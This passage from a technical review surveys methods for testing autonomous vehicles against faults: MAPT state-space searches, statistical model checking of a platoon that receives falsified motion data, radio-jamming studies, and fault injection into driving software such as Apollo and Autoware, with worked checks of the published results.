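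Arcile used this scene to compare the two tools. The cars' positions after 3 s and their travel times differed by at most 0.52%, with the largest difference in the middle car's travel time. But similar travel times do not guarantee similar TTCs. If one car closes on another at only 0.5 m/s, an error of 0.1 m in the gap changes the TTC by 0.2 s.

If the simulator reproduces a crash, rounding in the checker's model did not cause it. If the simulator does not reproduce the crash, the counterexample may be a false alarm, but a run with slightly different timing could still crash. Replaying counterexamples cannot reveal collisions that the checker missed because of rounding.

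Simulations can also probe a limit that the checker has found. Suppose the checker works in whole metres and finds that a starting gap of 12 m is always safe, while 11 m can lead to a collision. An engineer could then simulate gaps between the two. A collision at 11.4 m would prove that this gap is too short, but even a thousand simulations without a collision at 11.6 m would not prove that 11.6 m is safe. The engineer would therefore have to keep to 12 m.

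If 300 independent random simulations produce no collisions, the chance of a collision is below 1% per run, with 95% confidence. But that chance depends on how the simulator chooses the message delays. The near miss of 1.03 s in Scenario 1 needs a message that takes exactly 30 ms. A simulator that draws delays from a continuous range of 30 to 40 ms would almost never produce one, while the checker always includes it. With slightly different clock offsets, the same order of events would be common.

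The cars in Arcile's case study do not communicate, so the study could not include radio faults. The method would allow them if the simulator also modelled messages.

### A model built on regular cycles

The group's other response is a new type of model, the MAPT (multi-agent system with timed periodic tasks), with its own search algorithms. Arcile and colleagues set out the theory in 2019. *Models for the dynamic exploration of the state spaces of autonomous vehicles* (Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel, 2020) is a shorter account that focuses on the searches.

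In a MAPT, each agent repeats a cycle of fixed length and has one clock, which resets to zero at the end of the cycle. Every action has a time window and can change data that all agents share. No agent has to wait for another. VerifCar's vehicles work in much the same way, but a MAPT can store positions and speeds as real numbers, so it does not need VerifCar's rounding.

A MAPT must never return to an earlier state. Traffic scenes meet this condition because the cars' positions only increase. If all the cars stopped, the condition would fail unless the model also counted elapsed time. This could matter in fault tests, because a policy may well stop a car when its radio fails.

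Many orderings lead to the same state, and the search makes use of this. If two messages arrive at nearly the same time, either order usually has the same result, so the two paths split and rejoin in the shape of a diamond. A breadth-first search examines all states at one depth before it goes deeper, so it can detect the duplicates, but it reaches the end of the road only when it has almost finished. A depth-first search gets there quickly, but unless it stores every visited state, it explores everything after a diamond twice. After 20 diamonds in a row, it would explore the rest of the scene about a million times.

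Arcile and colleagues combine the two methods by dividing the state space into layers. The border between two layers is a moment when each agent is at a known point in its cycle. In Scenario 1, 180 ms would be a suitable border, because by then the messages from A and C are certain to have arrived and B's is certain to be still on its way. The search is breadth-first within each layer, which removes duplicates, and depth-first from one layer to the next.

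Some diamonds extend over several layers. To detect these, the search groups states on a border that have the same values for the "strong" variables and differ only in "weak" ones, then explores each group together. A car's position is a strong variable because its next value depends on the present one. A weak variable can take a new value regardless of its old one. An expert has to decide which variables are strong and which are weak.

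### Skipping time steps

Time in a MAPT advances in whole units. Most of these steps change only the clocks, so the accelerated semantics skips them. Suppose one message can arrive between 30 and 40 ms and another between 35 and 60 ms. From time zero, the search jumps straight to 40 ms instead of taking 40 steps of 1 ms. At that point, both messages can still arrive in either order. Arcile and colleagues prove that the accelerated search preserves every possible sequence of actions. It does not preserve all clock values, so queries about exact times require the slower version.

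Arcile and colleagues tested the searches on three models from VerifCar. Model 3 is Scenario 2 with negotiation. Judging by their UPPAAL times, Models 1 and 2 are probably the same scenario with the base policy and with roadside control.

| Full search | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7,751 | 52,732 | 285,944 |
| UPPAAL | 5 s | 36 s | 379 s |
| Breadth-first, not accelerated | 14.5 s | 144 s | 574 s |
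| Breadth-first, accelerated | 10.8 s | 52.1 s | 420 s |
| Layered, no weak variables | 11 s | Over 50 hours | Over 50 hours |
| Layered, 6 of 39 variables weak | 11 s | 250 s | 2,015 s |
| Layered, 30 of 39 variables weak | 11 s | 71 s | 667 s |

Acceleration helps most in Model 2, which has a wider time window for one of its actions. UPPAAL still completes a full search faster than any of the new methods, but layers let the search reach the end of some run early. In Model 3 this takes 7.2 s with 30 weak variables, compared with 420 s for the breadth-first search.

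### Looking for a collision first where it is likely

Because a layered search can choose which states to explore next, a heuristic can direct it towards the states most likely to satisfy the query. To find a low TTC, for example, the heuristic estimates how soon one vehicle will draw level with the other and gives priority to the states where this happens soonest. Arcile and colleagues tested four queries on Model 3, all of which are true:

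| Query | Breadth-first | Layered, random order | Layered, with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can B arrive before A? | 416 s | 234–357 s | 131 s |
| Can A take 15.9 s or longer? | 427 s | 167–340 s | 149 s |
| Can the TTC of A and C fall to 1.14 s? | 292 s | 247–547 s | 103 s |
| Can A and B collide? | 95 s | 277–483 s | 13 s |

UPPAAL needs about 106 s to build the state space and can then answer further queries of this kind almost at once. The heuristic search starts over for each query. It finds the collision eight times faster than UPPAAL but has no clear advantage for the other three queries.

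A heuristic cannot help if no collision exists, because the search has to cover every state. A full search takes 667 s on Model 3, while UPPAAL takes between 34 and 370 s to show that a query is false. Heuristics are therefore useful for finding faults that cause a crash, but UPPAAL is faster at proving that a fault is harmless.

A MAPT search can also compute every indicator in a single pass. Each state stores the lowest and highest indicator values reached on the way to it, and the search treats two states as identical only if these values match too. For Model 3, one pass of 708 s gives the arrival orders and the bounds of all travel times and worst TTCs, while UPPAAL takes 3,553 s with bisection.

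### Which questions a MAPT can answer

UPPAAL mostly does not allow nested queries, but a MAPT search does, such as EF (p and EF q), which is true if q can happen after p. Arcile and colleagues used this form to check whether A can arrive before C after coming within 1 s of a collision with B. It cannot, and the search took 680 s. A can still arrive before B after such a near miss, which took about 10 s to find. A table in Arcile's thesis swaps these two times.

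The same form could express whether a collision can follow a fault. If the receiver fault is permanent, UPPAAL can check this too, with the query EF (collision and not receiver_ok).

The MAPT searches do not return counterexamples, which is a serious drawback for fault testing. An engineer could use a heuristic search to find a dangerous fault, then check that fault in UPPAAL to obtain a counterexample.

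Neither paper on MAPTs reports a test with an injected fault. The method would suit lost messages better than longer delays. A lost message would leave the layers intact, because the sender still goes through its cycle at the usual times and only the shared data change. A longer delay could remove the layers. With delays of 0 to 90 ms in Scenario 1, C's message can arrive between 30 and 120 ms, B's between 70 and 160 ms, and A's between 100 and 190 ms. The pattern repeats every 100 ms, so from 100 ms on, at least one message is always in its arrival window, and Arcile and colleagues' test for borders would find none.

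## Corrupted data in a platoon

VerifCar's fault experiments drop messages but do not corrupt them. A corrupted message can do more harm than a missing one, because the receiver treats it like any other message. The danger is greatest in a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under coordinated control, where each car's acceleration depends on a steady stream of position and speed data.

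Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a platoon of four cars in UPPAAL and made one of them report false motion data. They treated this as an attack and designed the false data to be hard to notice. The model represents the attack only as wrong values in messages, so the results also apply to an accidental fault with the same effect. A badly calibrated accelerometer could be such a fault if the car calculated its speed and position from the accelerometer's readings.

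### How the controller keeps the gap

The platoon has a leader and three followers, cars 1 to 3. Each car sends its position, speed and acceleration over a mobile network to a central controller, which computes an acceleration for every follower and sends it back. A companion study, *Severity of Attacks in a Vehicle Platoon by Model-Based Simulation* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026), explains that central control allows longer platoons than direct radio between cars, but needs network coverage along the whole route.

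Each message takes 33 ms on average, in either direction. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so most are short but there is no upper limit, and about 5% exceed 100 ms. VerifCar's assumptions exclude such delays.

Every 10 ms, the controller computes each follower's acceleration u with a rule called cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC):

u = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₀ − 0.3(v − v₁) − 0.1(v − v₀) − 0.04(D − d)

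Here v is the follower's speed, a₁ and v₁ are the acceleration and speed of the car in front, and a₀ and v₀ are those of the leader. D is the target gap of 11 m and d is the actual gap. The follower copies the average acceleration of the two cars and brakes if it is faster than either or if the gap is too short. If both cars ahead drive at a steady speed and the follower is 1 m/s faster than both with a gap of 10 m, the rule gives −0.3 − 0.1 − 0.04 = −0.44 m/s².

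The controller calculates d from the positions that the cars report. No car measures the gap with its own radar, so a false position goes straight into the rule.

### Clocks that run at variable rates

In an ordinary timed automaton all clocks run at rate one, which is why VerifCar stores positions as integers and updates them every 100 ms. UPPAAL SMC, the statistical version of UPPAAL, lets the modeller set a clock's rate in a location's invariant. Under the invariant `x' == v && v' == a`, the clock `x` changes at `v` m/s and the clock `v` changes at `a` m/s². If `a` is negative, `v` decreases. Such clocks can represent the continuous movement of a car instead of measuring time.

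Each car has six of these clocks. Three hold its real position, speed and acceleration, and three hold the values it reports. The two sets agree until the fault begins. An automaton then moves from a location called DYNAMICS to one called DYNAMICS_ATTACK, where the reported values change at different rates from the real ones. VerifCar's model does not separate real values from reported ones.

Variable clock rates turn the model into a hybrid automaton, which in general cannot be searched exhaustively. The search of a timed automaton finishes because its clocks advance together, so their values can be grouped into finitely many cases. This grouping fails when one clock's rate depends on another's value. UPPAAL SMC therefore simulates the model many times and estimates probabilities.

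### Estimating a probability from random runs

Statistical model checking requires the modeller to specify how likely each possibility is. In this platoon model, the network delays are random, and the leader follows one of three driving patterns with equal probability. In two patterns, the leader gets up to speed with either constant or linearly growing acceleration. In the third, it alternates between accelerating, holding its speed and braking. UPPAAL SMC draws the delays and driving pattern anew for each run and counts the runs in which the property holds.

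Huang and Kang (2019) list three kinds of query: estimating a probability, testing whether it exceeds a given value, and simulating runs to plot chosen variables. The platoon study uses estimation and simulation.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, one needs

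N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the bound is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. It does not depend on the size of the model, which is the main advantage over an exhaustive search. Halving the error requires four times as many runs. UPPAAL SMC often needs fewer runs than the bound because it stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough, as Bernardeschi, Pagani and colleagues (2025) explain in their slides on the study.

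An estimate with an error of 0.05 is useful if the true probability is 0.4, but not if it is 0.001. If the collision probability is 0.001, there is a 48% chance that 738 runs will contain no collision. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision. Bernardeschi and colleagues acknowledge that an event with a very small probability may not appear in any run, and that raising the confidence enough to catch it requires a lot of computation.

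### A small error that ends in a crash

In the fault experiment, car 1 starts to report false data 30 s into the run. It reports its real acceleration plus an error of A sin(2πt/10), where A is the amplitude. The speed and position it reports contain matching errors, so the three values remain consistent. Bernardeschi and colleagues simulated amplitudes of −0.08 and +0.08 m/s², less than a hundredth of the acceleration due to gravity.

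Without the fault, all three gaps settle at 11 m. With A = −0.08, car 1 gets steadily closer to the leader and hits it. The model stops both cars instantly on impact, and cars 2 and 3 run into them. With A = +0.08, car 1 keeps falling further behind the leader, and no cars collide.

A wave that swings equally in both directions might seem harmless, but the error in speed does not average out to zero. Adding up the acceleration error over time gives a speed error of

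(5/π)A × (1 − cos(2πt/10)).

The term in brackets ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1. So with A = −0.08, the speed car 1 reports is on average 0.127 m/s too low.

Because the car in front of car 1 is the leader, its rule simplifies to

u = a₀ − 0.4(v − v₀) − 0.04(11 − d).

The controller raises car 1's acceleration until its *reported* speed matches the leader's, which makes its real speed 0.127 m/s too high. The gap term does not correct this, because the reported position falls behind the real one at the same rate. The controller keeps the reported position 11 m behind the leader while the real car closes the gap, which takes 11/0.127, or about 86 s. Once the controller has settled, the reported gap stays within about 0.2 m of the target, so a monitor that read the same messages would detect no problem with the gap until the crash.

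The article gives the wave's frequency as 1 Hz, but the term 2πt/10 repeats every ten seconds, which is 0.1 Hz, and the slides also give 0.1 Hz. The average speed error is A/(2πf), where f is the frequency. At 1 Hz, the error would be only 0.013 m/s and the gap would take more than 14 minutes to close, so the published two-minute run could not have ended in this crash.

### When the 86 seconds begin

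The formula for the position error contains the term (5/π)At, where t is the time since the start of the simulation, so the error is already 3.8 m when the fault begins at 30 s. A preprint of the article, *Statistical model checking for the analysis of attacks in connected autonomous vehicles*, shows the update that adds this error to the reported position. The formula predicts the crash at about 86 s into the run, or 56 s after the fault begins.

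The same update also adds (5/π)A to the reported speed, although the formula gives a speed error of zero at that moment. If the reported speed then follows the reported acceleration, the drift could be twice as fast. Neither version of the article lists the clock rates needed to check this.

The initial jump also makes the fault easier to detect. A car cannot move 3.8 m in an instant, so a controller could reject the message by simply comparing consecutive positions. An error that started from zero would pass this test but would take the full 86 s to close the gap.

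### The car behind

Bernardeschi and colleagues describe the result at +0.08 as a loss of efficiency, since car 1 only falls back. But the control rule suggests that car 1 would hit car 2. The controller still places car 1 at 11 m behind the leader and keeps car 2 another 11 m behind that supposed position. As the real car 1 drifts backwards at 0.127 m/s, it should close the gap to car 2 in the same 86 s.

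The published run shows no such crash, even though the article states that car 2's controller uses the false position. Perhaps the model gives car 2 the correct position. A query for collisions between cars 1 and 2 alone would show whether it does, and therefore whether one sign of the error is harmless or both are dangerous.

### How soon the gap error passes 15%

A detector needs time to recognise false data before the gap between cars changes much. Bernardeschi and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that a gap differs from 11 m by more than 15% (1.65 m) at some point in the first ten seconds of the fault. The query calculates each gap from the cars' real positions, not the reported ones, and subtracts 4 m for the length of a car.

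FORESEEN's *Report on the process to build a formal model* (2025), from the Italian research project behind these studies, describes such a sweep of A from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.002. The article and the project report give the resulting probabilities as curves, not tables. Very small amplitudes have no effect within ten seconds, and larger ones make the platoon more likely to leave the permitted range. The report gives the probability as 0 for very small amplitudes, but its query computes the probability that all gaps *stay* within 15%, which should then be close to 1.

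The control rule allows a rough prediction of where the curves should rise. The figures below ignore the network delay and the slow response of the engine, and assume that the gap is exactly 11 m when the fault begins:

| Amplitude (positive or negative) | Error in the real gap after 10 s, with the initial jump | The same, without the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s² | 0.9 m (8%) | 0.3 m (3%) |
| 0.04 m/s² | 1.7 m (16%) | 0.6 m (5%) |
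| 0.06 m/s² | 2.6 m (24%) | 0.9 m (8%) |
| 0.08 m/s² | 3.5 m (32%) | 1.2 m (11%) |
| 0.10 m/s² | 4.3 m (40%) | 1.5 m (14%) |

With the jump, the error passes 15% at an amplitude of about 0.038. In a perfectly regular platoon, the probability would go from 0 to 1 at that point. The leader's random driving should make this change more gradual, because the gap at the start is not always exactly 11 m. Without the jump, no amplitude in the tested range would bring the error to 15%. Much of the effect in the first ten seconds therefore probably comes from the sudden change in position rather than from the slow drift that later causes the crash.

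A ten-second query is also weak evidence of long-term safety. At an amplitude of −0.02, the gap error after ten seconds is well within the limit, but the gap still closes at 0.032 m/s and would be gone in just under six minutes.

### False data and false commands

The companion study compares errors in the data a car sends with errors in the command it receives. Bernardeschi and colleagues used co-simulation, which couples separate simulators for the cars' physics and the controller. Their platoon has nine cars and a target gap of 10 m. They simulated 96 driving scenarios with various faults, 2,016 runs in all, each lasting 180 s with the fault starting after 60 s. FORESEEN sorted the runs by their worst outcome:

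| Fault | Runs | No problem | Too close | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False data from the leader | 576 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| False data from car 1 | 288 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| False data from car 4 | 288 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| False commands to car 1 | 384 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| False commands to car 4 | 384 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The controller can compensate for false commands because it still uses the real gap. Suppose a fault adds a constant A to car 1's acceleration. The gap changes until the gap term cancels the error, which happens when 0.04(d − D) = −A. The gap error is then −25A, so for A = 0.08 the gap is 2 m too short. In a two-page version of the study, Bernardeschi, Lettieri and colleagues fitted a line to their simulations and found an error of −25.41A − 0.06, close to this value. By the same rule, a 10 m gap disappears at A = 0.4, and in the simulations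 car 1 hits the leader above that amplitude.

The collision rate for false data is the same whichever car sends it. The study uses three error waves: a slow one, a fast one, and the sum of both. Running 96 scenarios with each wave gives 288 runs for car 1, so the 67% collision rate would fit if both waves with a slow component always caused a crash and the fast wave never did. This agrees with the formula A/(2πf), which gives a slower drift for a faster wave.

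The same count allows only one sign of A, which the study gives as 0.08. If A was positive in all 288 runs, car 1 was falling back and any collision was probably with car 2. The co-simulation would then support the suspicion that a positive error is also dangerous.

The percentages apply only to the chosen set of runs and are not estimates of crash risk on a road. Adding a second fast wave to the set would have lowered the collision rate without making any platoon safer.

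### When a platoon's messages stop

*A Simulation-based Methodology to Assess the Impact of Jamming Attacks* (Malik, 2024) tested a platoon of four vehicles against radio interference. The tool, ComFASE, combines simulators for traffic, platoons and wireless networks, and changes the signal itself instead of deleting messages. Each vehicle broadcasts its data ten times a second, so the platoon loses 40 messages in one second of complete interference.

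The control rule is the same as in the Pisa studies. With the default settings in Malik's formula, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04. Unlike in those studies, each vehicle computes its own acceleration and measures the gap to the car in front with its own radar.

| Interference | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| A signal that cancels messages at vehicle 2, directly behind the leader | 7% |
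| The same at vehicle 4, the last in line | 26% |
| The same at all vehicles | 27.5% |
| Fake signals that resemble real ones | 47% |
| Strong noise at all vehicles | 48% |

Vehicle 4 is more vulnerable than vehicle 2 because it is furthest from the leader, where the leader's signal is weakest. With strong noise, vehicle 2 is the first to hit another vehicle in 41% of the collisions, vehicle 3 in 43% and vehicle 4 in 16%. As in the co-simulation, these rates depend on the chosen start times, durations and strengths.

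When a message is lost in a platoon, the vehicle keeps using the last value it received, which is now wrong. A radio failure is most dangerous while the platoon is accelerating. The followers keep accelerating on the old data, and if the leader then brakes, they run into it or into each other. Malik found fewer collisions when the interference began during braking, since the vehicles were already slowing down. In VerifCar, by contrast, vehicles lose only the information about each other's intentions when a radio fails.

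Radar does not prevent these collisions because the rule gives it so little weight. With a target gap of 11 m, the gap term adds only 0.04 × 11 = 0.44 m/s² of braking even when two cars are about to touch. That is too little to stop a car that is still copying an old acceleration of 1 m/s².

Radar would help much more against the slow drift in the Pisa model. If car 1 measured its real gap to the leader but still reported a speed 0.127 m/s too low, the speed terms would accelerate it by 0.4 × 0.127 = 0.051 m/s². The gap term would balance this once the gap was 1.27 m too short, so car 1 would settle about 9.7 m behind the leader instead of hitting it. Bernardeschi and colleagues did not test this or any other countermeasure.

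Other groups have worked on countermeasures, which Malik reviews:

- Segata and colleagues gave vehicles several independent radio links and a way to fall back to autonomous or manual driving when they fail. They showed that this is feasible, but a poorly designed switch can itself make the platoon unstable or cause a collision.
- Patounas and colleagues implemented and tested a system that detects and handles both noise and falsified data.
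- Van der Heijden and colleagues proposed switching to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which needs no messages, after their simulations showed that the CACC rule is highly sensitive to interference.
- Shahriar and colleagues added synchronised emergency braking, but did not test it against interference.

Switching to ordinary cruise control works only if the vehicle notices the fault. A timer can easily detect missing messages, but not false data that arrive on time. To detect false data, the vehicle needs a second source to compare them with, such as a neighbouring car's radar.

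The size of an injected error affects how useful the test is. In *SUFI*, Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) injected wrong gaps and speeds into simulated driver-assistance functions, including CACC. Their smallest error makes a gap appear 75% longer, so a car 20 m behind another receives a reading of 35 m. They restricted the errors to positive values because negative ones made the vehicle brake hard immediately. Errors of this size quickly reveal a weakness, but a plausibility check could catch many of them. The error that causes the platoon crash is so small that it may pass as normal noise.

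### Is a following controller a decision policy?

The CACC rule sets acceleration from sensor data or messages but does not control direction, so it is only half of a decision policy. In the Pisa model, a computer outside the vehicle applies the rule.

More importantly, the two can fail in different ways. VerifCar's policy compares possible manoeuvres and rejects those that conflict with another vehicle's path, so one missing message can make it choose a different lane. The CACC rule turns each input error into a proportional output error, without comparing alternatives or checking for collisions. Because the errors are proportional, its failures look like a slow drift and can be calculated by hand.

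On balance, it makes sense to treat the CACC rule as a simple decision policy in fault tests, since its output determines whether the car crashes. But the natural repair is a different kind of decision, about whether to trust the messages, lengthen the gap or leave the platoon. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* examines an agent program for such choices. These choices have few options and clear conditions, so ordinary timed automata suit them well, while the CACC rule needs a hybrid model.

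### A platoon whose members change

*Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and three followers, with vehicles joining and leaving the platoon. The followers join after 3, 6 and 9 s, and one leaves after 60 s by moving to another lane. It announces its departure on a broadcast channel, and the car behind it then follows the next car ahead. All communication is perfect and immediate, so the study tests the platoon on difficult roads and with weak engines, but not with false data.

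The model adds wheel slip and friction to the cars' physics. The Pisa group tried four road surfaces, three target gaps and four limits on engine torque, and checked for collisions over 300 s. On dry asphalt with a 15 m gap and a limit of 900 Nm, none of the 138 runs had a collision. At 97% confidence, this shows only that the probability of a safe run is at least 0.97. If the real collision rate were 1%, 138 runs would still all be free of collisions a quarter of the time.

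On ice, with the same gap and a limit of 300 Nm, only 459 of 1,271 runs (36%) had no collisions. The published interval of 30 to 36% seems slightly too low for these counts. Most crashes were between the last two cars. In one example run, the cars behind the departed vehicle sped up to close the gap it had left, and the last one could not slow down in time.

The model may exaggerate this danger. The leader follows its commands without a friction limit and brakes at up to 0.25 m/s² even on ice. The followers' grip depends on the height of the car's centre of mass and the distance between its wheels. With the dimensions that Bernardeschi and colleagues use to illustrate the friction forces, a follower on ice can brake or accelerate at only about 0.245 m/s². It cannot match the leader's acceleration of 0.33 m/s², so it falls behind and later has to catch up.

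Limiting the torque to 100 Nm prevented collisions on ice when the target gap was 10 m, but at this limit the cars cannot hold their formation. Even on dry asphalt with a 20 m target, the gap behind the leader grew on average to 4.3 times its intended length. The low limit seems to prevent collisions mainly by letting the cars spread out.

Bernardeschi and colleagues plan to study attacks on sensors, actuators and communication with this model. A good first fault to inject would be the loss of the message announcing that a car is leaving the platoon. If the car behind misses this message, it keeps following a vehicle that is now in another lane and ignores the one now in front of it. The modeller could add this fault with a single optional transition. Because the loss would be one discrete event, UPPAAL SMC could estimate how the collision rate changes with the probability of losing the message.

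## Faults injected into driving software

The Pisa platoon controller relies on the positions cars report, while VerifCar's policy always reads the true positions. A real vehicle must estimate its neighbours' positions from laser, radar and camera data, and the software that does this can fail in ways that neither model includes. Engineers therefore also inject faults into complete driving software while it drives a simulated car.

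In such a test, the fault is code that alters a value as it passes between parts of the software. Each test covers a single drive and can take several minutes.

### The first tools

AVFI, presented in 2018, was one of the first tools to inject faults throughout a driving system. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos, Durães and Cunha, 2025) describes how AVFI could disable a camera or laser scanner, flip bits in a neural network, or change the commands to the brakes and steering. It ran in the open-source driving simulator CARLA and measured how many missions the car completed and how many traffic violations it committed. In preliminary tests, faults caused violations that did not occur in fault-free runs.

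In the same year, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. They began with a hazard analysis, which lists situations where a wrong command would be dangerous, such as accelerating when close to the car in front. They then triggered faults in these situations, which exposed more hazards than injecting faults at random.

### Choosing faults with a Bayesian network

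DriveFI uses a learned model to choose which fault to inject and when. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested it on two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*.

They measure safety by the quantity

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels if it brakes to a halt at its maximum comfortable deceleration. They calculate δ both along and across the road, and treat the edges of the lane as obstacles. The car is safe while δ is positive in both directions. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

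DriveFI predicts the effect of a fault with a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability distribution of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The arrows follow the flow of data in the driving software, for example from the planned throttle value to the throttle command and on to the car's speed. Jha and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults. The selection then works as follows:

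1. The simulator runs a drive without faults and records every variable in each scene. A scene corresponds to one camera frame.
2. For each scene and each candidate fault, DriveFI sets the affected variable to its faulty value in the network. This cuts the variable's links to its usual causes but keeps its effects, so a false throttle command changes the predicted speed but not what the camera saw.
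3. The network gives the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one time step later, and DriveFI calculates δ from them.
4. If δ is no longer positive, DriveFI keeps the fault and later injects it in the simulator.

In one example, the car drives at 33.5 m/s when another car moves into its lane, which reduces δ from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment, a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes δ negative, and the car crashes. A second earlier, when δ was still 20 m, the same fault would probably have been harmless.

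### How much better than random?

Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 possible faults, each of which sets one of the software's outputs to a wrong value, such as full throttle. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days, at nine minutes each. Their tool, DriveFI, selected 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these (82%) led to a hazard when injected. The 460 hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes.

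The four hours presumably cover only the selection, because simulating 561 faults at nine minutes each would take three and a half days. Selection and simulation together would still be about 170 times faster than trying every fault.

By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks revealed no hazards. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the selection method, because the random faults must have been of a different kind. If they had come evenly from the same list, about 23 should have been hazardous. Some of the random faults were single flipped bits in the graphics processor. Only 1.93% of these led to a wrong command, and the software recovered every time. Driving software recalculates everything many times a second and smooths its outputs, so a brief error usually disappears before the car reacts to it. Another 7.35% of the injections crashed or froze the software, which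 Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to handle.

It is also unclear how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed, since nobody simulated the 97,839 it rejected. The network predicts only one time step ahead, so DriveFI would probably not select a fault that does its damage slowly, like the drift that closed the platoon's gap over a minute or more.

### False perceptions at a junction

Driving software can miss a car because the lens is dirty, a neural network failed to recognise the car or a processor was overloaded. The decision policy receives the same wrong information in each case, so Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inject the error directly by altering vehicle positions as they pass from perception to control. They call any such false perception a hallucination, whichever component causes it.

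The simulated car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The control module predicts when the junction will be free, picks the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and sets the throttle and brake to reach it.

The six types of false perception have 20 settings in total, such as which car is missing or how long the delay is. Nascimento and colleagues ran each setting with five probabilities (1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%) and two durations (permanent and intermittent), which gives 200 combinations. The program makes one random draw at the start of the run to determine whether a permanent fault occurs, and a new draw in every control cycle, about 70 times a second, for an intermittent fault. Each combination had roughly 50 runs, for a total of 9,661 valid runs, and there were another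 8,695 baseline runs without injection.

Nascimento and colleagues report odds ratios instead of collision rates. The odds of a collision are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the ratio compares them with the baseline. The standard errors in their tables imply a baseline collision rate of about 1.3%, from which the other rates follow:

| False perception | What the control module receives | Odds ratio | Approximate collision rate |
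|---|---|---|---|
| None | Positions with ordinary sensor noise | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed detection | One of the first three cars is absent | 5.20 | 6.4% |
| Blind region | All cars within a strip 40–60° wide are absent | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5–25° | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | There is an extra car that does not exist | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 s old | 1.81 | 2.3% |
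| Linear drift | All distances to the junction are wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The increase for linear drift is not statistically significant. Over all types together, the collision rate is about 3.9%.

Small changes to a fault can matter more than its type. Rotating the picture by 25° to the right multiplies the odds of a collision by 7.2, but none of the rotations to the left has a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 s has no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 s, in which a crossing car at full speed covers 8.7 m, triples the odds.

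The rates in the table understate the danger of a fault, because many of the runs contained none. A permanent fault with a probability of 1% is absent from about 99 runs in 100. Averaged over the five probabilities, only about 18% of the "permanent" runs contained a fault. The collision rate across all the "permanent" runs was about 4.8%. If the runs without a fault crashed at the baseline rate, those with one crashed about 21% of the time.

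### A loss of distance that the faults cannot explain

Nascimento and colleagues also measured the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic. It averaged 8.6 m in the baseline runs and 7.0 m in the runs with injection, and they attribute the shorter distance to the false perceptions.

The faults cannot be the only cause of the fall in average distance. In the permanent runs the average fell by 1.73 m, although only about 18% of these runs contained a fault. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with a fault, the average would have fallen by less than 1.6 m. The reduction is also nearly the same at a probability of 1% (1.62 m) as at 50% (1.77 m). Something else must have differed between the two groups of runs; for instance, the injection code may have slowed the control loop.

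The collision results look more reliable. At fault probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision do not differ significantly from the baseline, but they then rise steadily to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the faults actually occurred, which would settle the question. They also suggest counting failed crossings, because a phantom car might make the vehicle wait forever, and the run would count as a success if only collisions were measured.

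### When a sensor fails

Matos and colleagues inject faults one stage earlier, in the sensor data that the driving software processes. They connected CARLA to Autoware, an open-source driving system that developers have used in real shuttles and delivery robots. The injection code is in the program that passes simulated sensor data to Autoware, so Autoware stays unchanged.

A van drives a fixed route through a town. At one of five places, a sensor either stops sending data or starts sending very noisy data, and it stays faulty until the run ends. The places are the start of the route, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a final junction. Combining the five places, two faults and five kinds of sensor data gives 50 runs. Another 25 runs with normal noise levels all end without an incident.

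| Faulty data | Data stop | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Gyroscope (rate of turn) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| Laser scanner | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |

Eight of the 50 runs (16%) ended in a collision. A timeout means the van did not arrive within three minutes but did no harm. Because the results for gyroscope noise varied, Matos and colleagues repeated that test 25 times and got 14 collisions, 5 departures and 6 timeouts.

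Positioning faults did no damage because Autoware finds its position mainly by matching laser scans to a stored map. A Kalman filter combines this position with data from the other sensors, weighting each source by its expected error, and satellite data had little influence on this route. Matos and colleagues note that satellite data may matter more on an open motorway, where the laser scanner has few buildings to match.

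They give the severe positioning noise as about 10 m, but the standard deviation they used, 0.0002 degrees, is about 22 m of latitude. The noise was also easy to filter because it averaged out to zero. They did not test a constant offset or a slow drift, which caused the crash in the platoon.

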